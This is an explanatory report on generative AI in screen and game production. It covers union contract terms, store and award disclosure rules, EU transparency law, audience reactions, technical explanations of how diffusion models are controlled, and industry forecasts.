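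Neither side has defined "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that the producer has to show an advantage over both a human actor and a digital replica. This weakens the argument that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, because a replica can't be injured either and its owner gets paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects a dispute to take about a month and argues that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent. That seems plausible for a small role, where a month's delay could easily cost more than hiring an actor.

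The union had been expected to ask for a payment equal to an actor's wages whenever a studio used a synthetic. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The union therefore has a strong procedure, but no set payment for the use of a synthetic.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI can't count as a writer. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, the contract treats that person as the first writer, so the studio can't pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio must also tell writers when any material it gives them is AI-generated.

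Under the WGA deal, a writer needs the company's consent to use AI, and the company can't require a writer to use it. The main addition in 2026 is that a company must notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can then ask to discuss payment, according to the WGA's summary of the deal. The deal doesn't guarantee writers a share of the money.

Directors have a stronger claim over the harbour shot. Their 2026 agreement reinforces their creative authority over AI-generated footage, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. So the director could presumably object to the shot even if Netflix approved it.

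### Performers in games

Game performers have a different SAG-AFTRA contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, which runs until 31 October 2028. To consent to a digital replica, the performer has to sign a separate document or rider with a reasonably specific description of how the studio will use it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The description has to mention sensitive material such as racial slurs. In most cases a studio can't collect consent for future games when it first hires the performer.

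The studio owes a performer one session fee for every 300 lines of about ten words each generated with their replica, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*. For speech generated during play, where the lines can't be counted in advance, the minimum is 7.5 times the standard rate, according to GamesBeat. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike. Within 90 days of release, the studio has to report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

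According to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025), these protections apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer, a phrase the agreement doesn't clearly define. A studio might therefore use someone's recordings to make a voice that nobody recognises and owe nothing under the replica rules. If a studio makes a recognisable replica from outside material, such as a podcast interview, it needs consent but can usually negotiate any price. The law firm expects this option to make AI more attractive to producers. Clear union rules can also encourage adoption, since a studio that knows the price of a replica can budget for it.

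### Stores, awards and regulators

Distributors can refuse a film over gaps in its chain of title, but most of the newer rules on AI only ask for information.

Steam, the PC game store run by Valve, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. In January 2026 Valve revised the form to clarify that tools that save developers time aren't its main concern, according to PC Gamer. Developers have to disclose AI content that ships with the game and that players see or hear, including artwork, sound, story and translation. The new wording, quoted by GosuGamers, also covers the game's store page. If our harbour were in a game, the developer would have to disclose it, but not a script that renamed the harbour's image files.

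Code is less clear, because Valve's *Content Survey* still lists it as an example of AI content. The same guidance requires developers of games that generate content during play to explain how they prevent illegal material, and Valve refuses live-generated adult sexual content.

CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 Steam releases, in which the share disclosing AI use rose from 1.7 percent in January 2024 to 49.9 percent in October 2026. According to Chen's *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (2026), small independent studios account for most of the rise, so it is weak evidence about the major studios in Animum's survey. The contrast with those studios makes sense because a developer working alone is the artist, the employer and the client, and needs nobody else's approval to use AI.

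The Oscars have narrower rules. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences published its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* on 1 May 2026, covering films with a qualifying cinema release that year. Only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" can compete for the acting awards, and a person must have written the screenplay. Rottenberg reports in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* that the Academy can also ask how a film used AI and how much humans were involved. The harbour would break neither the acting rule nor the screenplay rule. A replica is harder to judge, and the Academy declined to tell Euronews (2026) whether an AI-generated performance by the late Val Kilmer would be eligible.

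In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and for those that use them professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on generated images, sound, video and text. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Cobalt. The July amendment that postponed many of the Act's other duties left the Article 50 duties largely unchanged, as Ropes & Gray explains.

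The film's producer would have to disclose a deepfake, which the Act defines as realistic AI content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and could pass as authentic. An invented harbour probably doesn't qualify, but a convincing view of Hamburg in ruins might. For an obviously fictional work, the producer only has to disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a line in the credits may be enough. Europe's advertising standards body has complained that the European Commission's guidelines interpret "deep fake" more broadly than the law's wording, according to Net Influencer.

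### What audiences think

Studios have some reason to fear the audience's reaction. In August 2026 Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* when he noticed an odd animated segment and realised that it used generative AI, which he found "really off-putting". Roth drew heavy criticism on social media when he admitted that the film contained AI-generated elements, according to *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026). His reputation clearly suffered, but it's harder to tell whether the film lost any ticket sales. Telling viewers beforehand might have spared Roth the accusation of hiding the AI use, but would probably not have won over people who dislike the technology.

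Audience attitudes depend on how AI is used. Advanced Television reported that in Luminate's 2025 research, 46 percent of film and television consumers were uncomfortable with AI that replicates living or dead actors, while 30 percent were uncomfortable with AI illustrations in animation. A background harbour seems closer to the second case, though Luminate's published results don't cover backgrounds in live action. People who feel uncomfortable may still watch the film.

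Chen reports that Steam games with AI disclosures average fewer positive reviews, but AI may not be the reason. Many of them come from small studios, whose games may have fewer players or less polish for reasons unrelated to AI. Chen also reports that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to disclose AI, which fits that explanation. A fair test would compare similar games at similar prices.

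Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, is convinced that disclosure is a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a developer to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Epic runs a rival store, so he has an interest in criticising Steam. Most people in the industry appear to disagree with him. In a March 2026 GamesIndustry.biz survey that Chen cites, 88.4 percent of games workers supported disclosure, and close to half disagreed with Valve's decision to limit it to content that players consume.

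Artists can also be reluctant. Animation Magazine's *New Report from Luminate Predicts Animation Jobs Most Likely to Be Impacted* describes especially strong opposition among concept artists, some of whom have already lost work to image generators. Even if the effects artist has every permission, some colleagues may refuse to work on the harbour.

### The Kennedy group's proposal

A group of film-makers and technologists thinks part of the problem is the word "AI". Kathleen Kennedy, the producer of *Jurassic Park*, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began organising private meetings on the subject in November 2023. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* that the group held a larger event with 120 participants in August 2026 and released its first public framework.

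The group wants Hollywood to distinguish between kinds of AI, since the term covers everything from familiar post-production tools to generated performances that replace actors. It proposes the category "Human Generative Workflows" for work in which people keep detailed creative control over the generative technology. An artist might qualify by sketching a harbour, generating each building separately and repainting the results to match the light, but presumably not by typing one sentence and accepting the first picture.

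The best argument for the proposal is that it could replace blanket bans. An employer that now forbids all generative AI could allow the first method and still forbid the second. Shared terms would also help a contractor explain a request to several clients. The meetings included people who could get such terms adopted, among them studio executives, Oscar-winning film-makers and prominent people from Silicon Valley.

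But a category doesn't give staff permission to use AI, and Netflix or a union can ignore it. The dividing line is also unclear. An artist who generates 40 images of a harbour and picks one has made a choice, but may have had little control over any of them. Control over the result also doesn't settle whether the developer had permission to use the pictures that trained the model, and many artists object most to training without permission. A studio could also meet the standard while employing half as many artists, if those who remained controlled their tools closely.

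Rushfield attended the meetings, so his account isn't independent. He can't reveal the full list of participants, which makes it hard to know how many do the kind of work the framework describes. The proposal seems most likely to help employers write better rules for early, low-risk work. It helps less with final images, where clients also worry about ownership and confidentiality.

### What if the artist doesn't ask?

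The artist could also generate the harbour without telling anyone. This probably happens sometimes, because many generators run in a web browser and approval can be slow, but there is little evidence that it's common.

Animum's figures don't show that anyone broke a ban, because every respondent who uses AI could work at a studio without one. Many probably have permission or work at a studio with no rule against what they do.

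Bahamonde reports that Hollywood companies are adopting AI while hiding their plans from the public, which is different from staff hiding AI use from their employers. The report draws on job advertisements, which are evidence that the companies themselves are interested in AI. According to Bahamonde, Disney, Netflix and Amazon were recruiting for creative work such as effects and dubbing, while Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony put more emphasis on marketing, distribution and audience analysis.

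The AI-generated placeholder text in *The Alters* is a closer example of unapproved use, since the company's checks missed it, but the designer may not have broken a rule by using it. Unapproved use may well contribute to the gap between 63 and 17 percent, but permitted individual use would be enough to produce it.

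## Why is it hard to control what generative AI produces?

Generative AI is hard to control because a written request leaves most of a picture unspecified, and the model fills the gaps differently each time it starts from new random noise. The model also produces a finished image, without the layers or movable parts that artists use to make corrections. An effects artist may generate a convincing ruined harbour within minutes, then spend the rest of the day trying to get the same harbour with a shorter crane.

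### From noise to a picture

Most video generators and many image generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise. To train one, a developer adds noise to millions of pictures and adjusts the model until it can predict what the noise was. For each number in a picture, such as the brightness of a pixel, the training software calculates:

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

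The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. Suppose the original value is 0.8, the noise is −0.5 and a is 0.64. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.34. If the model predicts the noise correctly, the software can reverse the calculation and get 0.8 back. If the model predicts −0.4 instead, the software gets 0.725, and training adjusts the model to reduce such errors.

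To make a new picture, the software gives the trained model noise with no picture underneath:

1. A text encoder turns the written request, or prompt, into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The computer fills a grid with random numbers.
3. The model predicts which part of the grid is noise, taking the text into account.
4. The software removes some of that noise and returns to step 3, often 20 to 50 times, though faster models need only a few rounds.
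5. A decoder turns the cleaned-up grid into pixels.

The early rounds mostly settle the large shapes, such as where the quay ends and the water begins. Later rounds add details such as the rust and the ripples. To save computing time, the grid is usually much smaller than the picture. The original Stable Diffusion, for instance, represents an image of 512 by 512 pixels as a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, so each cell represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

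A video model starts with noise for a whole clip and cleans up the frames together, which helps them match. The next clip normally starts with new noise.

### Why one word can change the whole picture

The text affects every part of the grid in every round, so an artist can't change the word "crane" and expect only the crane to change. Many generators also exaggerate the text's influence, because otherwise the picture may follow the prompt only loosely. They predict the noise twice, once with the text and once without it, and combine the results:

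guided prediction = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

A common setting for the guidance scale w in Stable Diffusion is 7.5. If the prediction for one number is 0.20 without the text and 0.24 with it, the guided prediction is 0.50. If the artist then adds the word "short" before "crane" and the prediction with the text rises to 0.26, the guided prediction becomes 0.65. A change of 0.02 in the prediction has become a change of 0.15. Each round builds on the previous one, so a slightly different outline in the second round can become a different building by the twentieth.

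The model has also learned which things tend to appear together. Short cranes may be more common in small fishing ports, so shortening the crane could also shrink the warehouses behind it. The Canadian company Shy Kids had this problem in 2024 when it used an early version of OpenAI's video generator Sora to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. According to fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024), because balloons usually have strings, the model often added one that hung down the front of the man's shirt. Sometimes the balloon had a face or wasn't yellow.

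### What a fixed seed can do

The random numbers in step 2 come from a formula that starts with a single number, called the seed. An artist who keeps the seed, prompt, model and settings the same will get the same picture again, apart from tiny differences that can arise between graphics cards. The artist can therefore recover last week's harbour, or change one setting and see its effect. Professional pipelines also depend on this determinism.

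But following a director's note requires a small change in the request to produce an equally small change in the picture. With a fixed seed, adding "short" to the prompt often keeps the rough layout but changes the windows, the boats and the pattern of the rubble. A fixed seed is even less useful for showing the harbour from the opposite side, because the same noise tends to put large shapes in the same places on the screen, and a new camera position should move them.

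A seed also works only with the model that produced the original picture. If an online provider replaces the model halfway through a production, the old seed gives a different harbour. Film-makers in China told 钛媒体 that upgrades can make their prompts and working methods useless (*AI做电影，远比想象中难*, "Making films with AI is far harder than imagined", August 2026). One of them, Li Muyang, made a feature with several generations of video models, and the shots differ visibly in sharpness. Remaking the older shots would have cost far more, and Li couldn't predict how much.

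### What a director's note demands

Suppose the director likes the harbour but wants thinner smoke, a shorter crane and a slightly blurred background. In a conventional VFX shot, the smoke, the crane and the buildings are separate layers, so the compositor can fade the smoke without touching anything else. A depth map, which records how far each point is from the camera, makes it easy to blur only the distant buildings.

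A generator typically returns one flat picture. According to fxguide, the early Sora could not supply depth maps or mattes, the masks that separate one element from another. Other software can now estimate both from a finished picture, but it can't recover what was behind smoke, for example, because the generator never made that part of the image. Even cutting out a solid object can be difficult. *Estudio sobre tecnologías emergentes en las industrias de la creación de contenidos*, a study by Meijide, Arenas and colleagues with Spanish government funding, lists lighting, noise, shadows and changes of scale among the things that make automatic cutting-out unreliable.

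The colours may also be too coarse. Many generators produce 8-bit files, which have 256 levels each of red, green and blue, while VFX artists usually work with 16-bit files, which have 65,536. Suppose the darkest part of the harbour sky runs from level 10 to level 20 in an 8-bit file. If the compositor makes it four times brighter, the range becomes 40 to 80, but it still has only 11 levels, now four apart, and the sky may break into visible bands. A 16-bit file has about 2,570 steps in the same original range.

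The 16-bit files used in VFX also normally store values brighter than white. In an 8-bit picture, the sun and a white sail may both have the maximum value of 255, so darkening the shot turns both the same grey. A VFX file can record that the sun is 20 times brighter than the sail, so the sun stays brighter when the shot is darkened. Saving an 8-bit picture as a 16-bit file doesn't restore the missing information. Developers have begun to address this problem. For example, Luma AI's video model Ray3, released in September 2025, can export 16-bit files.

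Keeping details consistent from one shot to the next is harder. An audience will notice if a scar moves to the other cheek, and the *Air Head* team had only very detailed descriptions to keep the balloon the same between shots. Things can also move within a shot. Liu Haiyang, who directed the AI work on a Chinese feature, told 钛媒体 that when three people sit talking in a tavern, their positions may shift after a few seconds. Another director, Yang Liang, finds errors less noticeable in exteriors, because viewers have no doors and windows to measure against.

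Kévin Mendiboure found calm dialogue harder to make than fights in the AI-generated short *Catacombs*, as he explains in Creative Bloq's *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*. The generators often broke the 180-degree rule, under which the camera stays on one side of an imaginary line between two people who are talking, so that one always looks right and the other left. If the camera crosses the line, both may seem to face the same way, as if talking to a third person. Fights were easier because the cuts are fast and the audience expects some confusion.

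### Why character animation is harder still

Character animation is especially difficult for AI because an animator and a video model produce different things.

An animator poses a character using its rig, or digital skeleton. The animator sets the pose at certain frames, called keyframes, and the software calculates the frames in between. For example, the elbow may be bent by 40 degrees at frame 48 and by 90 degrees at frame 60. If the director wants the character to hesitate for another third of a second before reaching for the door, the animator delays every keyframe after the hesitation by eight frames. The gesture, face, coat and lighting stay the same.

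A video model outputs only pixels, so an artist can't select a character's elbow or move a keyframe. To hold a pose for eight frames, the artist can freeze the picture, but that also freezes the character's hair and any curtains in the shot. Otherwise the artist has to generate the clip again, and the new performance may be worse. Even a perfect clip isn't enough for a game, where the character has to respond to the player, for example by reaching for whichever door the player chooses.

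Acting is also hard to describe in words. "She hesitates slightly" could mean a pause of six frames or 16, with the eyes on the door or on the floor. A human animator may misunderstand the note too, but can then correct that one detail.

Google DeepMind tested this with professional animators while making the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, about a woman named Ada who can't sleep. The researchers trained Google's video model Veo further on the artists' pictures. According to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, the model could then produce scenes with a character who looked like Ada from a written prompt, but her movement was random and often bizarre. So the animators made rough versions of her performance in their usual software, and Veo turned these into finished images in a painted style.

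That leaves most of the acting to the animator, while AI takes over much of the work on the character's appearance. This can help a lot, as it did with Ada's bun, which must always stick out from her head and never cover her face. That is simple in a drawing but impossible for a solid 3D shape seen from every angle. Veo changed the bun's shape smoothly as her head turned, which would have required special controls in an ordinary rig.

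Amazon had similar trouble with its animated short *Flicker*. The team trained AI models on its own artwork and guided them with 3D characters and sets, but the output still drifted at random. The director, Cris Fudge, says in Amazon's *How animated short Flicker came to life* that the crew was spending more time cleaning up mistakes than telling the story. Amazon scientist Seungbae Bang then found a way to match the positions of the characters' rigs to the AI's output, which gave the animators more precise control over the poses. Amazon reports that this "significantly reduced" the drift but gives no measurement. It also promotes its own AI tools on the same page, so its claim of improvement is less credible than its description of the problem.

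An artist could also generate a 3D character instead of a video, then turn it round, light it and put a rig inside it. But a model that looks right standing still may crumple when its arm bends, because the small surfaces that make up its skin have to follow the joints. A modeller may need to rebuild that part by hand.

### Ten generations for every shot

The Spanish short *La triste figura* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much trial and error generative AI can involve. Galán (2026), in *Magnific Originals debuta en la animación generativa con IA*, reports that the team made about 1,200 generations to get the film's 120 shots, or about ten per shot. The film lasts 11 minutes, so the average shot is five and a half seconds long.

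The team began with a hand-drawn storyboard and sheets that fixed the characters' costumes, proportions and expressions, rather than relying on prompts alone. It generated most of the video with Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's successor to the model that had alarmed Hollywood in February. Even so, capes appeared on the wrong side, swords doubled and the windmills' sails lost their shape as they turned, and the team had to discard hundreds of takes. It also tried synthetic voices, but they handled the drama and Cervantes's vocabulary poorly, so two human actors voice Don Quixote and Sancho Panza.

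Ten people made the film. Galán says it took four months but dates the work from 1 July to 20 September, which is just under 12 weeks. Reason Why's *Este corto sobre Don Quijote se ha creado con Magnific* (2026) also gives 12 weeks. That is fast for 11 minutes of animation, so a ratio of ten to one doesn't mean the method is inefficient.

Planning is difficult because ten attempts per shot is only an average. Suppose each generation has a one in ten chance of being good enough, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that a shot still isn't finished after 20 attempts is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, and after 30 attempts it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. In a film of 120 shots, about 15 would need more than 20 attempts and about five would need more than 30, but nobody could tell in advance which shots those would be.

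The ratio also depends heavily on how many details have to be right. If a shot has five important details and the model gets each one right 63 percent of the time, all five will be right in about 10 percent of attempts, so a usable shot takes ten attempts on average. If the director drops one requirement, such as which shoulder a cape hangs from, the average falls to about six. If the director adds a sixth detail that is just as difficult, it rises to 16. This calculation treats the details as independent, which real details aren't, but it shows why a studio with strict standards could have a much worse experience than a small team using the same software.

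Reported ratios are far higher for other films. The first 22 minutes of *Hell Grind*, an AI feature shown at Cannes in 2026, contain 253 shots. According to 钛媒体, its makers generated 16,181 videos to get them, or about 64 per shot, as well as 10,701 still images. If the videos were ten seconds long, watching them all once would take about 45 hours. The average shot is about as long as in *La triste figura*, so shot length doesn't explain the higher ratio. The team may have been more demanding, or the scenes more difficult.

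The figure for *Air Head* is less reliable. Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids guessed that the team generated 300 times as much footage as it used, but he also mentioned "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds for a film with a minute and a half of footage. Even 999 clips of 20 seconds would be only 222 times the footage used. He was also comparing lengths of footage, so his figure can't be compared with a count of attempts per shot.

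Computing costs are a smaller problem for a major studio than for an individual. Li Muyang told 钛媒体 that 15 seconds of video from Seedance 2.5 cost 39 yuan. At that price, 1,200 clips would cost 46,800 yuan, less than $10,000. The studio also has to pay people to write the prompts, review the clips and repair the best one. It can't tell a client exactly when they will finish.

Mendiboure saves money by testing prompts at low resolution. These tests only show that a prompt works, whereas a rough preview in ordinary 3D software shows what the final image will contain. He then has to generate several high-quality versions and choose among them. He once spent about ten hours on ten seconds of film.

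Sometimes the lack of control doesn't matter, or even helps. Mendiboure had planned to film a confession in profile, but the generator produced an extreme close-up from above, and he liked it so much that he changed the scene. In *Seedance 3.0 и новые нейросети меня не волнуют. И вот почему*, Горохов writes that his studio, the Russian VFX company CGF, has no entirely AI-generated shots in its projects. But its artists send each other generated pictures, sometimes with a note that only one small spot is right. Such a picture would be useless in a film, but sending it can replace a long phone call.

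### Tools that add control

Artists can avoid some of the trial and error by giving the model more than a prompt. A reference image shows what a character or place should look like, and a start frame sets the first image of a clip. Mendiboure calls start frames the most important factor in making the result look real, but they don't determine what happens five seconds later. A front view of a coat also doesn't show the back, so he made sheets showing each character from several angles, which he had to update when characters were injured.

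ControlNet, the add-on used for the hallucination in *La Mesías*, can guide a diffusion model with a sketch or a depth map as well as filmed footage. Its developers copied part of the original model and trained the copy to use the guide, leaving the original unchanged. The copy's output steers each round of noise removal. For our harbour, an artist could sketch the crane at the right height and have the model add the rust. ControlNet controls the position of objects much better than their material, so the crane may have the right outline and still change colour between shots. Someone also has to draw the sketch or build a rough 3D version first.

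An artist can use inpainting to change only one part of a picture. The artist paints a mask over the crane, and the model generates new content inside the mask while the software leaves everything outside it unchanged. This comes closest to what the director asked for. Google's researchers used a similar tool to add a tuft to Ada's hair without remaking the shot.

The mask can cause its own problems, though. If the crane is reflected in the water and the mask doesn't include the reflection, the shortened crane will still have a tall reflection. If the mask includes the water, the model may change the waves. In a five-second shot, the mask also has to follow the crane through 120 frames, and the new part must stay the same in all of them.

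A character who appears in hundreds of shots may justify training the model further. Doing this for a whole model takes a lot of memory, so many artists use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition and leaves the original numbers alone. A model contains many large tables of numbers, called matrices. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 values. LoRA represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin ones:

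new matrix = original matrix + B × A

At a setting called rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each has 65,536 values, so the artist trains 131,072 values, less than 1 percent of the original 16.8 million. The product of B and A still has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, but it can change the original only in a limited number of ways. This is often enough to teach a model one face or one style of painting.

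A LoRA learns whatever the training pictures have in common. If the character wears a red coat in all of them, the model may treat the coat as part of her body and include it even when she is in the bath. The faces of two characters in the same shot can also blend. A LoRA works only with the model it was made for or a closely related one, so it may be useless after an upgrade. Google doesn't say whether it used LoRA for Ada, but her appearance improved while her movements remained random, which shows the limits of this kind of training.

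In ComfyUI, artists can combine these tools in one diagram. One box (called a node) loads the model, another holds the prompt, others add a LoRA or a ControlNet sketch, and the last saves the picture. Users can download complete diagrams, called workflows, from specialist websites or build their own (Siabato-Morales, 2026, *Teaching audiovisual media in the age of generative AI*).

Besides confidentiality, the main advantage for a studio is that the saved diagram records how an artist made a picture, including the seed. A colleague can open it a month later, replace one sketch and leave the other settings alone. This makes generated images much more like other files in a pipeline. For one of the Google team's shots, a researcher used a custom ComfyUI workflow to turn rough 2D animation into the final look frame by frame.

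But the colleague also needs the same model and add-ons, which can take up tens of gigabytes. Siabato-Morales cites advice to use a graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, and notes that the models people can run on their own computers are reduced versions of much larger ones. Saving a ComfyUI diagram that uses an online model doesn't save the model. A studio may therefore have to choose between a local model it can keep unchanged for the whole production and a better online model that the provider can replace.

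These tools work best in combination, but combining them takes more work. An artist might draw the outlines, train a LoRA, generate 20 versions, inpaint the crane and then correct the colour by hand. Google says that none of the final shots in its film came from a single generation, even though its artists, unlike most VFX contractors, had researchers to build new tools for them whenever they got stuck.

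### Is this a limit of the technology?

In Animum's survey, 55 percent of respondents named lack of control and 10 percent named the limits of the technology, which Animum listed separately. But much of what film-makers describe as a lack of control is a limit of the technology. For example, giving Don Quixote two swords is a mistake that a better model would make less often.

Other problems would remain even if a model never made mistakes. It could draw a flawless harbour with a crane that isn't the height the director wants, because the prompt doesn't specify the height. It could produce a moving performance that nobody can edit. Fixing these problems takes different ways of giving instructions and different kinds of output, such as layers and rigs, as well as better pictures. Replacing a model in the middle of a film is a separate problem, because it is a business decision by the provider.

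Sostav's claim that the result shows technology isn't the main problem depends on how the answers are grouped. If lack of control counts as a technical barrier, between 55 and 65 percent of respondents named at least one technical barrier, depending on how many gave both answers. That is about the same as the 57 percent who named intellectual property and legislation. Even if every copyright question were settled, artists would still have to correct details in the output, such as the length of the crane.

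## Will AI be part of big productions by 2031?

In Animum's survey, 85 percent of respondents predicted that AI will be part of big productions by 2031. Some big productions already use AI, so the prediction is true today if it only means that someone uses AI somewhere in the pipeline. By 2031, AI will probably also be a standard, approved step at most major studios. It is much harder to predict whether AI will make a large share of the images audiences see.

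### What would make the forecast true?

The forecast, as Sostav words it, sets no minimum for how much AI a production would have to use. An expensive film released in 2031 would fit the forecast if a programmer working on it asked a chatbot for a script that renames image files. It would also fit if every shot went through an approved AI tool that cuts the actors out of their backgrounds, or if AI generated half of the finished shots.

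Chatbot-style use of AI is already common. In games, 94 percent of the studio leaders in the VAIA study reported some AI use. In film and television, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Netflix's creative partners had used generative AI in 300 titles in 2026 by mid-July, mostly after filming. Netflix had released its first AI-generated final footage only in April 2025. The 300 titles include smaller uses, so the two facts aren't directly comparable, but the technology has clearly spread fast.

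Animum's 17 percent roughly measures the share of companies where AI is a standard, approved step. That share could stay low even if everybody used AI, because a studio that tolerates AI without approving it hasn't made it part of the pipeline. The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era* reports that many studios take a "don't ask, don't tell" approach, according to Peter Woodbridge, who wrote a book on AI and entertainment.

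Some films do use AI to make most of their images, but they come from outside the major studios. For example, the start-up Higgsfield AI made *Hell Grind*, according to *How AI is becoming Hollywood's newest star* (Kell, 2026). Netflix's five-part documentary *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which would be less than 8 percent of the series even if each episode lasted only 45 minutes. Among the large companies, Amazon has probably come closest with *Moses*, in which AI generated much of the architecture and desert, but that is a three-episode prequel and not a blockbuster.

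### Studios are buying into AI companies

Netflix made the largest known purchase in March 2026, when it bought InterPositive, a company with about a dozen employees that the actor Ben Affleck had founded four years earlier. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) reports that InterPositive's software adjusts colours, applies effects and reframes shots that a crew has already filmed, and isn't meant to create a film from scratch.

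Netflix could pay as much as $600 million for InterPositive. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reports that Netflix paid less than that in cash and will pay the owners more if InterPositive meets performance targets. The maximum price is about $50 million per employee, but only 3 percent of the $20 billion Netflix may spend on content this year. Netflix probably wouldn't pay so much for a tool it meant to use on a handful of titles. In July, though, its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said it was still "early days" for results from the purchase.

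In other deals, AI companies have put money into studios. Google DeepMind invested about $75 million in A24, the studio behind the horror film *Backrooms*, in June 2026. The two will develop AI tools together, The Economist reports.

Lionsgate, which owns the *John Wick* and *Hunger Games* films, is a better guide to how such deals work out because it started earlier. In September 2024 it agreed to let Runway train a private video model on its library. Its vice chairman, Michael Burns, later boasted that he could have AI remake an action franchise as an anime in three hours. A year into the partnership, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that it had run into trouble:

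- Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 titles was too small to train a model for such ambitious projects. One person familiar with the deal said even Disney's would be too small.
- It was unclear whether Lionsgate could use everything in its own films, since actors may have rights in their faces.
- No single model was good at everything. One might produce convincing faces and another convincing crowds, so a studio needs several.

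Lionsgate continued to pursue AI, taking a stake in Runway in June 2026. According to Runway (2026), the two companies will develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes based on existing Lionsgate titles. That is a far more modest goal than remaking *John Wick* in a few hours.

Disney's $1 billion agreement with OpenAI in December 2025 covered more than 200 characters, according to Roytburg (2025) in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would drop Sora to simplify its product range, and the partnership wound down with it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) reports that, according to insiders, the companies had never finalised the deal and no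 money had changed hands.

The collapse is weak evidence that Disney has lost interest in AI, because OpenAI withdrew the product. But it shows that a supplier can withdraw a model, which is a risk for any production that depends on one.

### What do the job advertisements show?

Studios are also hiring for jobs that involve AI. In late June 2026, the Los Angeles Times counted about 250 vacancies at the main Hollywood studios, of which almost 30, or about 12 percent, involved AI. Semafor reported that Netflix, for instance, wanted a "Manager, Generative Workflows".

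Some of the jobs are close to production. Industrial Light & Magic, one of the employers in Animum's survey, was looking for supervisors to explore AI and other new technologies and develop new ways of working with them. Skywalker Sound appeared to be recruiting people to build its own models for soundtracks and separating voices. These details come from extracts in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*.

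Other jobs had little to do with making films. Three at Disney were in "content security", which includes guarding against piracy and assessing AI tools. Bahamonde reports that the AI jobs at four of the other studios were mostly in areas such as marketing. None of the vacancies was for building AI that writes scripts or replaces actors.

Twelve percent of vacancies is also very different from 12 percent of staff. Suppose a studio has 100 vacancies and five involve AI. If it cancels 60 of the others to save money, the AI share rises from 5 to 12.5 percent, even though there are still only five AI vacancies. This could easily have happened, because Hollywood is cutting costs. In November, The Ankler's *Hollywood's $10B in Cuts Loom* (2026) reported cuts at Disney, Skydance and Netflix. A second count in June 2027 would be more informative, especially if it gave the number of AI vacancies as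 well as their share.

### What are game publishers planning?

Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of *Final Fantasy*, has set one of the few AI targets that outsiders can check. In November 2025 it told investors that it aimed to use AI to automate 70 percent of its quality assurance and debugging by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, AI will be a standard part of making its games well before 2031, though automated testing won't add AI-generated images to them.

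EA plans to use AI in work closer to the finished game. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The first projects were tools that generate surface textures and preview whole 3D environments from written instructions. Ubisoft went further in November 2025 when it presented *Teammates*, a shooter in which players give spoken orders to AI-controlled characters. Ubisoft described it as an research experiment, not a game for sale.

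Developers' habits can change much faster than publishers' plans. *Over 85% of Japanese game developers use generative AI in game development* (Zotomayor, 2026) reports that use among Japanese developers surveyed by CESA rose from 51 to over 85 percent in only a year. *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI* (Haddick, 2026) reports that they also use it for some in-game assets. In GDC's surveys, whose respondents are mostly American, the figure rose by only four points between the last two editions, so the Japanese jump isn't a safe guide to the rest of the industry.

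### Why might it take longer?

A big game often takes five years or more to make, so many of the games due in 2031 are already in development. A team can start using a coding assistant at almost any point. Changing how the artists make characters three years into development is much riskier, because new characters have to match those in the finished levels. Films are usually quicker to make, but a franchise may have to keep a creature consistent across a decade of sequels.

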